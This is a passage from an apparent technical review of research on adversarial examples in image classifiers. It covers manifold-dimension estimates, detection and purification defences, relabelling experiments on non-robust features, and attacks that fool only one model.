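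Starting from photographs of trucks instead of noise would probably give a much lower participation ratio. The changes that make a standard network classify a truck as a cat are small compared with the differences between the photographs, so the altered images would keep nearly all of the original variance and their participation ratio would stay around 10. Yet these images would belong to the same perceptual manifold as the samples that gave 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the procedure from photographs but compared only the distances travelled. The distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two were strongly correlated across networks.

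They also studied CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. For images of CIFAR-10 size, the participation ratio was about 2,650 for both "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck". At CLIP's normal resolution, it was above 135,000 out of 150,528, and a string of random letters gave the same result as a meaningful description. These results would be expected if the estimate mainly reflected the starting noise. Salvatore and colleagues also required an unusually high similarity score of 0.6. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against such descriptions, so the sets they sampled would exclude most real photographs of cats.

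Their comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks is more informative. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower estimated dimensions, down to a participation ratio of about 250 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 150. The starting noise can't explain these lower values. For the networks with the lowest dimensions, the average squared distance between the starting noise and the final image was about 600. The squared distance between two unrelated noise images is typically only 512, so little of the starting noise can have survived. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples for the classes with the lowest dimensions were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

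However, part of this correlation follows from the method. A robust network changes its answer only after a large change to the image, and large changes overwrite more of the noise, which lowers the estimate. The fixed 90% confidence threshold adds to the effect, because robust networks typically give 60–70% confidence to test images they classify correctly and reach 90% only on images that are more extreme than most real ones. The results show that many networks confidently classify images that look like noise to people. They don't establish that a high-dimensional perceptual manifold causes adversarial examples, because the network's sensitivity to small changes could explain both the high dimension and the adversarial examples.

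### Distances inside vision-language models

*GeoDetect* looks for off-manifold behaviour in vision-language models by testing whether attacked inputs have embeddings unusually far from those of clean inputs. One of its scores is the average distance from an input's embedding to its ten nearest neighbours in a batch of clean ones. The paper reports detection as an AUC, the percentage of cases in which a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, so an AUC of 50 is no better than guessing.

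This score detected attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector almost perfectly on a version of CLIP, with an AUC of 100 on CIFAR-10 images and 99.65 on ImageNet. These attacks were designed to disrupt the embedding, so it isn't surprising that the embedding moved. Attacks on a later stage, where the model combines image and text, were much harder to detect. The AUC was 51.92 for the model ALBEF on ImageNet and 32.89 for another model, TCL, on a set of captioned photographs. In the TCL test, the attacked inputs were typically closer to the clean data than other clean inputs were.

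*GeoDetect* also reports attacks that included the detector's score in their objective. In image-text retrieval, these reduced the nearest-neighbour AUC to between about 50 and 74. A second score, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, held up better, with an AUC above 70 in 18 of 20 tests but only 52 and 32 in the other two. The paper calls the method robust to such attacks, which is too generous for the nearest-neighbour score. If the adaptive attacks still fooled the models, they show that an adversarial input doesn't have to leave the region of clean embeddings, although it often does when the attacker has no reason to keep it there.

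*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) reports a related tendency for attacks to push a model's internal representations towards directions that its next layer suppresses.

### Moving inputs back onto the manifold

If adversarial examples fool networks because they lie off the manifold, moving them back onto it should restore the right answer. Several defences apply this idea before classification. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards a more probable one. Defense-GAN searches for a similar image that its generative model can produce, and classifies that instead. Diffusion purification adds noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noise into realistic images. This is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation as well.

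PixelDefend's generative model assigned low probability to adversarial images, which supports the claim that they lie away from the data. But both PixelDefend and Defense-GAN looked much less effective as defences once researchers designed attacks specifically for them. Kindermans and Staats argue that the problem is practical, because learning the manifold accurately is extremely difficult. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since one can always blame a failed defence on a poor approximation of the manifold.

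Diffusion models produce much more realistic images, but purification with them has also done worse under stronger evaluation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a study in which robust accuracy fell to 16.8% once the evaluation controlled for the defence's randomness. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports two attacks on a purification defence. The first left accuracy at 69%, which the paper attributes to unhelpful gradients rather than a strong defence. The second used far more computation, taking two days on two high-end processors, and reduced average accuracy to 28.1% on 64 images that were initially classified correctly. With so few images, the uncertainty is roughly 11 percentage points either way.

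*NADD* (2026), which proposes another purification method, warns that a common way of computing gradients through a diffusion model can overstate robust accuracy. It tests robustness on only 512 images because full attacks need so much computation. High scores for these defences may therefore partly reflect how difficult they are to attack properly.

These failures suggest that current generative models cannot reliably undo an attack. They are weaker evidence against the off-manifold explanation, for two reasons. A generative model is itself a neural network, so an attacker can look for inputs that it moves to the wrong place. Classifiers also make errors on the manifold, so even a perfect projection could leave some images that fool them.

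A successful defence would also be ambiguous evidence, because adding noise can hide a faint perturbation whether or not the denoised image ends up on the manifold. Noise can also hide a faint pattern that predicts the label, so the defence would be expected to help somewhat even if adversarial examples arise from brittle features.

FONTS comes closest to a test with a perfect manifold. Projection almost always recovered the original image there, which suggests that an accurate projection could undo regular attacks. But Stutz and colleagues gave the search the correct letter and typeface. A real defence would have to identify the letter first, which is the classifier's original task.

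## Experiments that train on adversarial images with wrong labels

A network may fail on adversarial images because of leftover weights or because of faint patterns that really do predict the label. Measuring how far the images lie from the data can't distinguish these explanations, but Ilyas and colleagues found a way to do so. Suppose a change to an image makes a network answer "cat". If the change only exploits that network's leftover weights, it contains no information about cats. If it imitates a faint pattern found in real cats, a second network should be able to learn the pattern from the altered images and then recognise cats in ordinary images.

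They built several new training sets on this principle, trained ordinary networks on them, and tested those networks on unaltered images.

### Matching a robust network's activations

One of these sets, the *robust dataset*, is meant to keep only the features that a robust network uses. Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. Let g(x) stand for the activations in its second-to-last layer, from which the last layer computes the class scores. For each training image x, they searched for a new image x_r with nearly the same activations:

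$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

The search starts from a different training image, chosen at random, and changes its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps. To make a new dog picture, for example, it might adjust a picture of a truck until the robust network's activations match those for the original dog picture. The new picture is labeled "dog". Features that the robust network ignores should stay as they were in the truck picture, and because that picture was chosen without regard to the label, those features no longer predict it. Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee, however, that the search leaves the ignored features unchanged.

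As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of a standard network.

| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
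| Control dataset, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset produced a moderately robust network, so a network's fragility depends on the training images as well as the training method. The images in both new datasets start from unrelated pictures, so the difference in robustness must come from which network's activations they match.

The new network is still much less robust than an adversarially trained one. With an L2 budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on unseen images made in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from overfitting, and part from the difference between the constructed images and real photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with the usual L∞ budget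 of 8/255 and got a robust accuracy of only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. That is a much harsher test, since a change within that budget can have an L2 length of 1.74. They also found signs that robust datasets still contain non-robust features, so the procedure seems to weaken these features without removing them.

Pictures in the control dataset tend to look more like their starting image than the image whose activations they match, so a picture that began as a truck may still look like a truck although its label is "dog". A network trained on these pictures nevertheless labelled 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

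### A dog labelled "cat"

The relabelling experiments test this effect with a strict limit on how much each image may change. Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class t for each training image x and used PGD to find a nearby image that a standard network assigns to that class:

$$x_{adv}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon} L(x',t).$$

For example, an attack changes a photograph of a dog so that a network classifies it as "cat". The attack takes 100 steps, each lowering the network's loss for "cat". The total change is limited to an L2 length of 0.5, which is about 2.3 levels out of 255 per colour value if spread evenly over all 3,072 values. People still see a dog in the altered picture, but it goes into the new training set with the label "cat".

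After treating the whole training set this way, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on it from scratch. The training set contained no unaltered photographs. They then tested the network on ordinary images, including photographs of real cats, and counted how often it gave the true label.

They chose the target labels in two ways. One was to pick them at random, with every class equally likely. The dogs in the training set are then spread evenly over all ten labels, so the shape of a dog does not help predict the label. About one image in ten keeps its true label by chance.

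With the fixed rule, every image gets the label that follows its own in the list of classes. In CIFAR-10, all the dogs are labeled "frog" and all the birds "cat". The shape of a dog now perfectly predicts the wrong label. A network that learned only visible shapes would fit the training set but call the dogs in the ordinary test set frogs, and its accuracy there would be close to zero.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, attacks made on a robust network |
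|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, original images | 95.3% | 96.6% | – |
| Random labels, attacked images | 63.3% | 87.9% | 25.2% |
| Fixed rule, attacked images | 43.7% | 64.4% | 5.8% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, so the networks trained on either kind of wrong label had learned a good deal about the true classes. Their accuracy was also well above chance on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, at 55% for random labels and 44% for the fixed rule.

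The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret. This dataset groups 203 ImageNet classes, 118 of them dogs, into nine broad ones. Unless the test set was balanced, about 58% of its images show dogs, so a network could score well even if it got little else right.

### What the fixed rule can distinguish

The two explanations make opposite predictions for the fixed rule, as the earlier toy models show. In the classifier with 3,000 unused inputs, an attack shifts the unused coordinates slightly, and the rule then swaps the labels of the two points. A new classifier trained on these relabeled points learns the meaningful axis backwards, along with a small pattern on the unused axes. Real points are zero on those axes, so the pattern can't help, and the new classifier gets every real point wrong.

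The same procedure can be applied to the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and 3,072 weak ones. An attack of size 0.108 reverses the weak features so that they match the new label, while the strong feature still matches the old one. A nearest-centroid classifier trained on this data gives the strong feature a weight of −0.79 and each weak feature a weight of 0.054. On clean data, the weak features together outweigh the strong one, whose weight has the wrong sign, and the classifier is right 99.7% of the time.

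The measured 43.7% lies between these extremes but is far above what leftover weights alone would give. At least some of the patterns in the perturbations must therefore also occur in unaltered photographs of the target class.

Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the new network classified images by their visible shapes. They relabelled the test set by the same fixed rule, so that "frog" counted as the right answer for a dog. The network's predictions matched these shifted labels only 16.2% of the time. When they instead made the training images by attacking a robust network, the new network's predictions matched 65.5% of the shifted labels and 5.8% of the true ones. A perturbation of this size rarely changes a robust network's prediction, so it added little evidence for the target class to the images, and the new network learned the visible shapes.

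### Visible features can leak through

When labels are assigned at random, a visible feature such as a dog's shape does not predict the label before the attack, but PGD can make it slightly predictive by pushing it towards the target class. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the pictures labelled "cat" have values of 1.1 and −0.9 in equal numbers, which average 0.1. Those labelled "dog" average −0.1. A new network can learn from this small difference that higher values indicate a cat, even though no attack came close to reversing the feature's sign.

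Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this matters. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class scores as features. Because the scores are linear, he could prove how much any change of L2 length 0.25 would affect them. He then trained a linear classifier on each relabelled dataset using only these ten features. It scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set when trained on random labels and 6.81% when trained on labels assigned by the fixed rule.

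Part of the success with random labels comes from robust features. The published table gives a CIFAR-10 total of 63.3%, but Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet. Guessing would give 10%, so his ten features alone recover about a quarter of the new network's advantage over guessing. A robust deep network would have better features than a linear one, so the true share could be larger. The 25.2% that Ilyas and colleagues got by attacking a robust network is probably another sign of the same leak of robust features.

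The fixed rule doesn't have this problem. In the example with one feature, every picture labelled "cat" is now a dog with a value of −0.9, so the feature still points firmly the wrong way. This fits Goh's result of 6.81%, which is below chance. He concluded that the fixed-rule experiment is sounder and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of its accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues agree that leakage is a valid concern and say it was one of their main reasons for designing the fixed rule.

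### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the results may be due to the wrong labels rather than the perturbations. The labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about it. Training on them could be a form of *distillation*, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing one.

To show this, he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, until it reached 63.1% test accuracy. He labelled all 50,000 training images with its predictions and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new ResNet-18 trained on these unperturbed images with these wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures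 and these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network must be learning the same features as the old one, as they had claimed, rather than copying its weights, because their experiments work even when the two networks have different architectures. In their example, a mediocre network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which helps it a little in recognizing real frogs.

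This reply is convincing on the main point. Wallace showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbation, but the information in his experiment comes from a different source. His unaltered images already contain something that led the first network to its wrong answers. Under the fixed rule, the label depends only on the original class, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify real images. Only the perturbation can connect a picture of a dog with real members of its new class.

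In a two-dimensional demonstration, Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, trained a small network to fit them all, and then trained a new network on adversarial versions of the points with the wrong labels. The new network labelled 23 of the original points correctly, while random guessing would average 16. This shows that one network can partly recover another's decision boundary even when that boundary reflects only chance. But Wallace tested the new network on the same points the first had memorised, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on new photographs, so what it recovered had to be useful beyond the first network's training set.

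Labels that match a network's predictions aren't enough for distillation. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a network, but a new network trained on them with the first network's predictions as labels doesn't learn to classify real images.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on fixed-rule data made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from this data were more vulnerable, after ordinary training, to attacks made for the ResNet-50. This pattern further supports their explanation of transfer, although five architectures is a small sample.

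### Why a perturbation contains information about the training set

Learning from perturbations has a simple theoretical explanation. An attack on a linear classifier changes the image in a direction set by the classifier's weights, which training formed by combining the training images. Each perturbation therefore contains, at low amplitude, what the classifier learned from those images.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and two classes, +1 and −1. They assume that the training images xₖ, with true labels yₖ, are nearly at right angles to each other. The network then has a linear decision boundary, and the perturbation that pushes an image towards a target label t is

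$$\eta=\epsilon\, t\;\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|},$$

where the λₖ are positive weights. It is a weighted sum of all the training images of one class minus those of the other.

If a new network trains on the perturbed images with their target labels tₙ, its answer for a test image z depends on the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\;+\;\epsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\big\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}.$$

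Here f(z) is the score of the original network, ⟨xₙ, z⟩ measures how similar a training image is to z, and the λ′ₙ are again positive weights. The left-hand term is the effect of the wrongly labelled photographs, and the right-hand term is the effect of the perturbations. When the labels are random, the contributions to the left-hand term mostly cancel. For a test image that resembles all N training images a little, the right-hand term is larger by a factor of about √N, so with enough data the new network gives the same answer as the original. For a test image that closely resembles a few training images and hardly any others, the effect of the wrongly labelled photographs can still be larger than that of the perturbations.

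The cancellation doesn't happen with the fixed rule, because the visible content is then consistently wrong. Kumano and colleagues have to assume that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features to cover that case. Their theory therefore explains the weaker of the two experiments, but for the stronger one it assumes much of what is in dispute. They also say that they don't consider whether the perturbations are robust or non-robust. A weighted sum of training images could well include patterns that people can see.

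Their proof also requires a perturbation budget that shrinks as the training set grows, which is unrealistic. Later the same year, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the restrictions on the budget and the data but required a very wide network. Each weight in such a network barely moves during training, which makes the mathematics nearly linear. The required width grows at least with the square of the number of input values, which is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10, although about 100 neurons were enough in their experiments on artificial data. The proof that the two networks agree on a test image also assumes that simplified versions of them agree on it, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

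Their first paper also repeats the experiments with other data and other kinds of attack. The L0 attack in this table changes only a few pixels, but it can change each of them by any amount.

| Data set and labels | L2 attack | L∞ attack | L0 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 77.1% | 77.2% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed rule | 42.8% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 54.8% | 61.4% | 10.5% |
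| Fashion-MNIST, fixed rule | 25.1% | 22.9% | 1.31% |
| MNIST, random | 92.9% | 89.1% | 28.4% |
| MNIST, fixed rule | 38.4% | 10.3% | 0.71% |

The random target in these experiments was always one of the nine wrong classes, so no image kept its true label. The CIFAR-10 figures confirm the original result. On MNIST, however, the fixed rule did no better than guessing under the L∞ attack and much worse than guessing under the L0 attack, evidently because the visible strokes outweighed the perturbations.

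Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to images of pure noise, which have no visible content for a network to learn from. Networks trained on these images reached about 28–33% accuracy on MNIST and 26–30% on Fashion-MNIST, but stayed at 10% on CIFAR-10. Networks can therefore learn something about simple images from perturbations alone, but on CIFAR-10 they have so far done so only when the perturbations were added to real photographs.

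### Medical images and drones

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the experiment with random labels on five collections of small medical images, including X-rays, ultrasound and tissue slides. They attacked each image with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and labeled it with its target class. New networks trained on these images scored well above chance on all five ordinary test sets. They reached 59.24% on the tissue slides of PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would give 50%.

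The effect therefore extends beyond everyday photographs. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the new networks must rely on non-robust features alone, but an experiment with random labels can't establish that. Goh's leakage test showed that robust features can also contribute, and Mouton and colleagues didn't run the version that assigns labels by a fixed rule, which would have controlled for them.

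In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) got a different result when they trained networks to tell drones from everything else. They attacked the images, assigned random labels and trained new classifiers, as in the original experiment. At the largest L∞ budget, 0.5, all three network types did no better than chance on the ordinary test set. Performance improved as the budget shrank, but generally stayed far below that of networks trained on the original data.

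This is weak evidence against Ilyas and colleagues because the attacks were so large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so the attack can destroy visible features as well as faint ones. Lau and colleagues chose large budgets because smaller attacks had little effect on their classifiers. They also trained only the last part of each network, so the new classifiers could use only features computed by the earlier part, which had been trained on ImageNet and was kept fixed. The study does show that an attack can succeed without producing a useful pattern, but Ilyas and colleagues had never denied this.

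*Natural Jammers* (2026) describes a 2023 argument that non-robust features help only in supervised learning, where networks train on labelled examples. If that is right, these features are shortcuts to particular labels rather than generally useful descriptions of an image. The relabelling results are consistent with this argument because they concern only supervised classifiers.

### How much ordinary networks depend on these patterns

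The relabelling experiments show that adversarial perturbations can contain information that generalises to real images, but they don't measure how much a standard network relies on it. A network can reach 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from faint patterns alone, and an adversarially trained network gets 90.83% while relying mostly on robust features. The two kinds of feature evidently overlap in what they predict, so we can't work out from either figure how much a standard network relies on each.

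The new network's preference for faint patterns over visible shapes, 43.7% to 16.2%, comes from images in which 100 steps of optimisation had made the faint patterns as convincing as possible to a standard network. In ordinary photographs these patterns are probably weaker, and they agree with the visible shapes, so a network might learn a different balance. Engstrom and colleagues add that some useful non-robust features in a dataset may be learnable only by certain architectures.

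Mouton and colleagues tried to estimate how much networks rely on non-robust features by comparing standard networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. On test images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and compression, it raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78% on PathMNIST and from 27.72% to 60.90% on OctMNIST. They attribute both changes to non-robust features, which they say help on clean images and hurt on corrupted ones. But adversarial training also makes a network less sensitive to small changes in general, which could explain much of its advantage on noisy images even if the standard network did not rely on non-robust features. To measure that reliance directly, researchers would have to remove these features from the images and leave the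 network unchanged.

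## Experiments that separate shared features from faults of one model

The relabelling experiments show that ordinary PGD attacks add patterns to an image that also occur in real photographs of the target class. But a network could also have weaknesses of its own, caused by its random initialization or its particular training run, and an attacker who looked for them might fool it without imitating anything in the data.

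### An attack that fools only one network

Nakkiran looked for such weaknesses by giving PGD a second goal. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target network, f, and ten more from different random starts as an ensemble, f₁ to f₁₀. For an image x of class y and a wrong class t, his attack minimises

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

If the image shows a dog and t is "plane", the first term pushes f towards "plane", while the second keeps the ensemble at "dog".

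A linear example shows why this could also avoid fooling networks outside the ensemble. Suppose each network's weights are the sum of a part s that all networks share and a random part rᵢ. Ordinary PGD moves the image along s + r, where r is the target network's random part. The ensemble term moves it in the opposite direction, along minus the sum of s and the average of the rᵢ, so s cancels and mostly r remains. Moving the image along r barely changes a new network's output, because that network's random part is unrelated to r.

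Nakkiran tested the attacked images on a newly trained ResNet-18. He then labelled each attacked training image with the next class in the list and trained another network on these images.

| Attack and budget | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Retrained network, true labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
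| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled the target model about as often as PGD did but almost never transferred to other models. A network retrained on the mislabeled adversarial images learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, so it did worse than guessing on the ordinary test set. He concluded that some adversarial examples exploit features that models share, others exploit faults of one model, and the attack method determines which kind an attacker finds.

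The 2.5% figure slightly overstates the case. The ensemble term rewards anything that makes the picture more dog-like to the other networks, so the attack may add faint dog patterns as well as avoid plane patterns. Under the fixed rule, these would mislead the retrained network further. With random labels they wouldn't, because the original class doesn't predict the new label. Crawford and colleagues ran the random-label version and got 11.3% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. The perturbations therefore contained almost nothing about the target class that a new network could use.

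In a reply printed with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues accept the result and argue that it strengthens their explanation of transfer, since new networks learned nothing from the images made by attacks that no longer transferred. Their claim that PGD must do more than leak a few faint patterns into the images is weaker. They base it on their own retrained network, which followed those patterns more often than the visible shapes, but in Nakkiran's L∞ experiment with ordinary PGD, the network followed the shapes more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

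### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no brittle pattern. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all black (every value −1) or all white (every value +1). Random noise moves each value by up to 0.1, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A linear classifier can identify the colour of every image, even if an attacker changes each value by up to 0.9.

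He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image, although the two colours differ by 2. The network had been robust after one epoch, before it fitted the wrong labels.

About 1,000 of the training images have wrong labels. To fit a white image labelled "black", the network has to distinguish it from other white images that differ only in their noise. It therefore becomes extremely sensitive to noise, including in new images. The deep network is overfitting in the way Tanay and Griffin described.

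Nakkiran illustrates the part of an attack that works on only one model as a step off the manifold, but his squares don't fit that picture well. Noise spreads each value over a range of 0.2, so a shift of 0.01 leaves about 95% of the values within the range of the data. A fault of one model can therefore appear among real data or very close to them. This task doesn't show how much label noise contributes to the fragility of networks trained on photographs.

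### How often ordinary attacks use such faults

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many successful PGD attacks exploit faults of one model, which they call adversarial bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same architecture and training method but different random starts. They averaged the four networks' class probabilities, written f̃(x), and compared the averages before and after the attack:

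$$\text{score}=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between real images of the two classes}} .$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A score near 1 means the attack changed the ensemble's output about as much as replacing the picture with a real one from the target class would, and a score near 0 means the output barely changed.

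The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. A successful attack counts as barely moving the ensemble if its score is below 0.10. The last two columns are for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), explained below.

| Budget | Robust accuracy, standard | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10, standard | Robust accuracy, SAM | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10, SAM |
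|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, 1/255, most successful attacks barely changed the ensemble's output, whereas almost none had so little effect at the usual budget of 8/255. However, few attacks succeed at 1/255. With a clean accuracy of 94.1%, the attacks that barely changed the ensemble's output correspond to roughly 18% of all test images at 1/255, 36% at 3/255 and 14% at 5/255.

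Faults of one model still exist at larger budgets, despite the fall to 0.2%. Nakkiran's attack had a budget of 8/255 and fooled its target on 98.6% of images, almost always without fooling a new network. The 0.2% reflects only the perturbations that PGD finds. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the label has flipped, and with a larger budget it evidently does this mostly through patterns that other networks also use.

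A low score at a small budget is also ambiguous. Suppose there are two classes, all five networks use the same brittle feature, and an attack on it reduces each network's lead for the right class by 2.5, measured before scores are converted to probabilities. If the attacked network started with a lead of 2 and the other four with a lead of 7, the attacked network now gets the image wrong, while the others' confidence falls only from 99.9% to 98.9%. This gives a score of about 0.06, so the attack counts as a fault of one model even though it exploited only a shared feature. Some of the 64.3% may therefore be images the attacked network was already unsure about.

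### Random crops and sharp minima

Crawford and colleagues checked their interpretation with the random changes used in training: horizontal flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. Training on these changes encourages a network to use features that survive them, but there is no reason to expect a chance fault to survive. The researchers attacked images with a budget of 16/255 and then applied the changes at random. The network still predicted the target class for 95.1% of the ordinary PGD images. For images made with Nakkiran's method, it predicted the target class for only 3.9% and returned to the true class for 85.7%.

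This large difference supports the distinction between the two extremes, but it doesn't validate the score for weak attacks, because the test used a large budget and an attack designed not to transfer. Nakkiran's method also has to satisfy two competing goals, so its adversarial examples may end up closer to the decision boundary, where a random change is more likely to undo the attack.

They also plotted the loss around a few attacked images. Around a low-scoring one, the loss for the target class had a narrow, sharp minimum, while around a high-scoring one it was about as flat as around an ordinary image. This suggested that SAM might help. SAM trains the network to keep its loss low even after a small, harmful change to its weights w:

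$$\min_w\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho}L(w+\epsilon,x,y)\Big].$$

The formula for sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles the one for adversarial training, except that the worst-case change applies to the weights instead of the image. Earlier work proposed that SAM therefore also teaches more robust features. SAM more than halved the share of low-scoring attacks at the three smaller budgets in the table. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, that share fell from 34.7% to 0.2% at a budget of 3/255.

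Crawford and colleagues tested whether the shared features had also become more robust by using the ensemble's gradients to guide an attack and measuring the smallest change that fooled the target network. On CIFAR-10, this was about 3/255 for both the standard and the SAM network, compared with 13/255 for an adversarially trained one. SAM seems to remove faults specific to one model but leave the shared features as brittle as before. It raised robust accuracy at 3/255 only from 3.7% to 7.5%, which supports the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that repairing the faults of individual models won't make networks robust.

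Paiton and colleagues found indirect evidence for the role of sharpness. Decision boundaries were more curved between a test image and an adversarial one than between two test images, and adversarial training flattened both. However, they didn't separate attacks that transfer to other models from those that don't, so the extra curvature may not be specific to faults of one model.

### Why robust datasets teach brittle features

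Ordinary training on a robust dataset, whose images match a robust network's activations, gives much less robustness than adversarial training. Faults specific to the new network might explain this gap, because the dataset could remove brittle features without preventing those faults.

Crawford and colleagues found that only 9.6% of successful attacks on the new network scored below 0.10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. Most attacks also changed the answers of other networks trained on the same robust dataset, which suggests that these networks had learned some of the same brittle features.

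Crawford and colleagues then built another dataset by matching the activations of the new network instead of the original robust one. Its images still looked like the pictures they started from, as happens when the activations come from a standard network. They conclude that robust features contain useful non-robust ones, so a dataset can't force a network to learn only the robust version. A picture that a robust network recognises by its outline may still have fine detail that predicts the label, and ordinary training can use that detail.

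### Does everything that networks share come from the data?

The ensemble score relies on the assumption that a pattern is in the data if several networks react to it. Crawford and colleagues cite *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022), which reports that repeated training runs with one architecture produce very similar decision boundaries. But it also reports that changing the architecture visibly changes the boundaries. Networks with the same architecture may therefore share features that come from the architecture as well as features of the data.

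In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) showed that a network's design can favour certain directions before training begins. They made artificial images in which a single direction determined the class and noise filled all the others. Modern convolutional networks fitted nearly all the training images whichever direction determined the class, but did well on new images only for some directions. Removing the pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network, made performance much more even across directions.

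They could find an architecture's preferred directions without any training data, by averaging how strongly untrained networks respond to changes in each direction. These preferences also affected real tasks. When the researchers rearranged CIFAR-10 to swap the information in the most and least preferred directions, test accuracy fell considerably, even though no information was lost. Movahedi and colleagues have since proposed in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) that the preferences persist through training.

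Two untrained networks can respond strongly in the same directions but with opposite signs, so an attack on one may not transfer to the other. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the angle between the attack directions of two networks that were learning to tell cats from dogs. At random initialization, the angle was close to 90 degrees, as it is for unrelated directions. After each network had taken one training step on a different batch of 128 pictures, the angle was below 40 degrees, although both networks were still 50% accurate.

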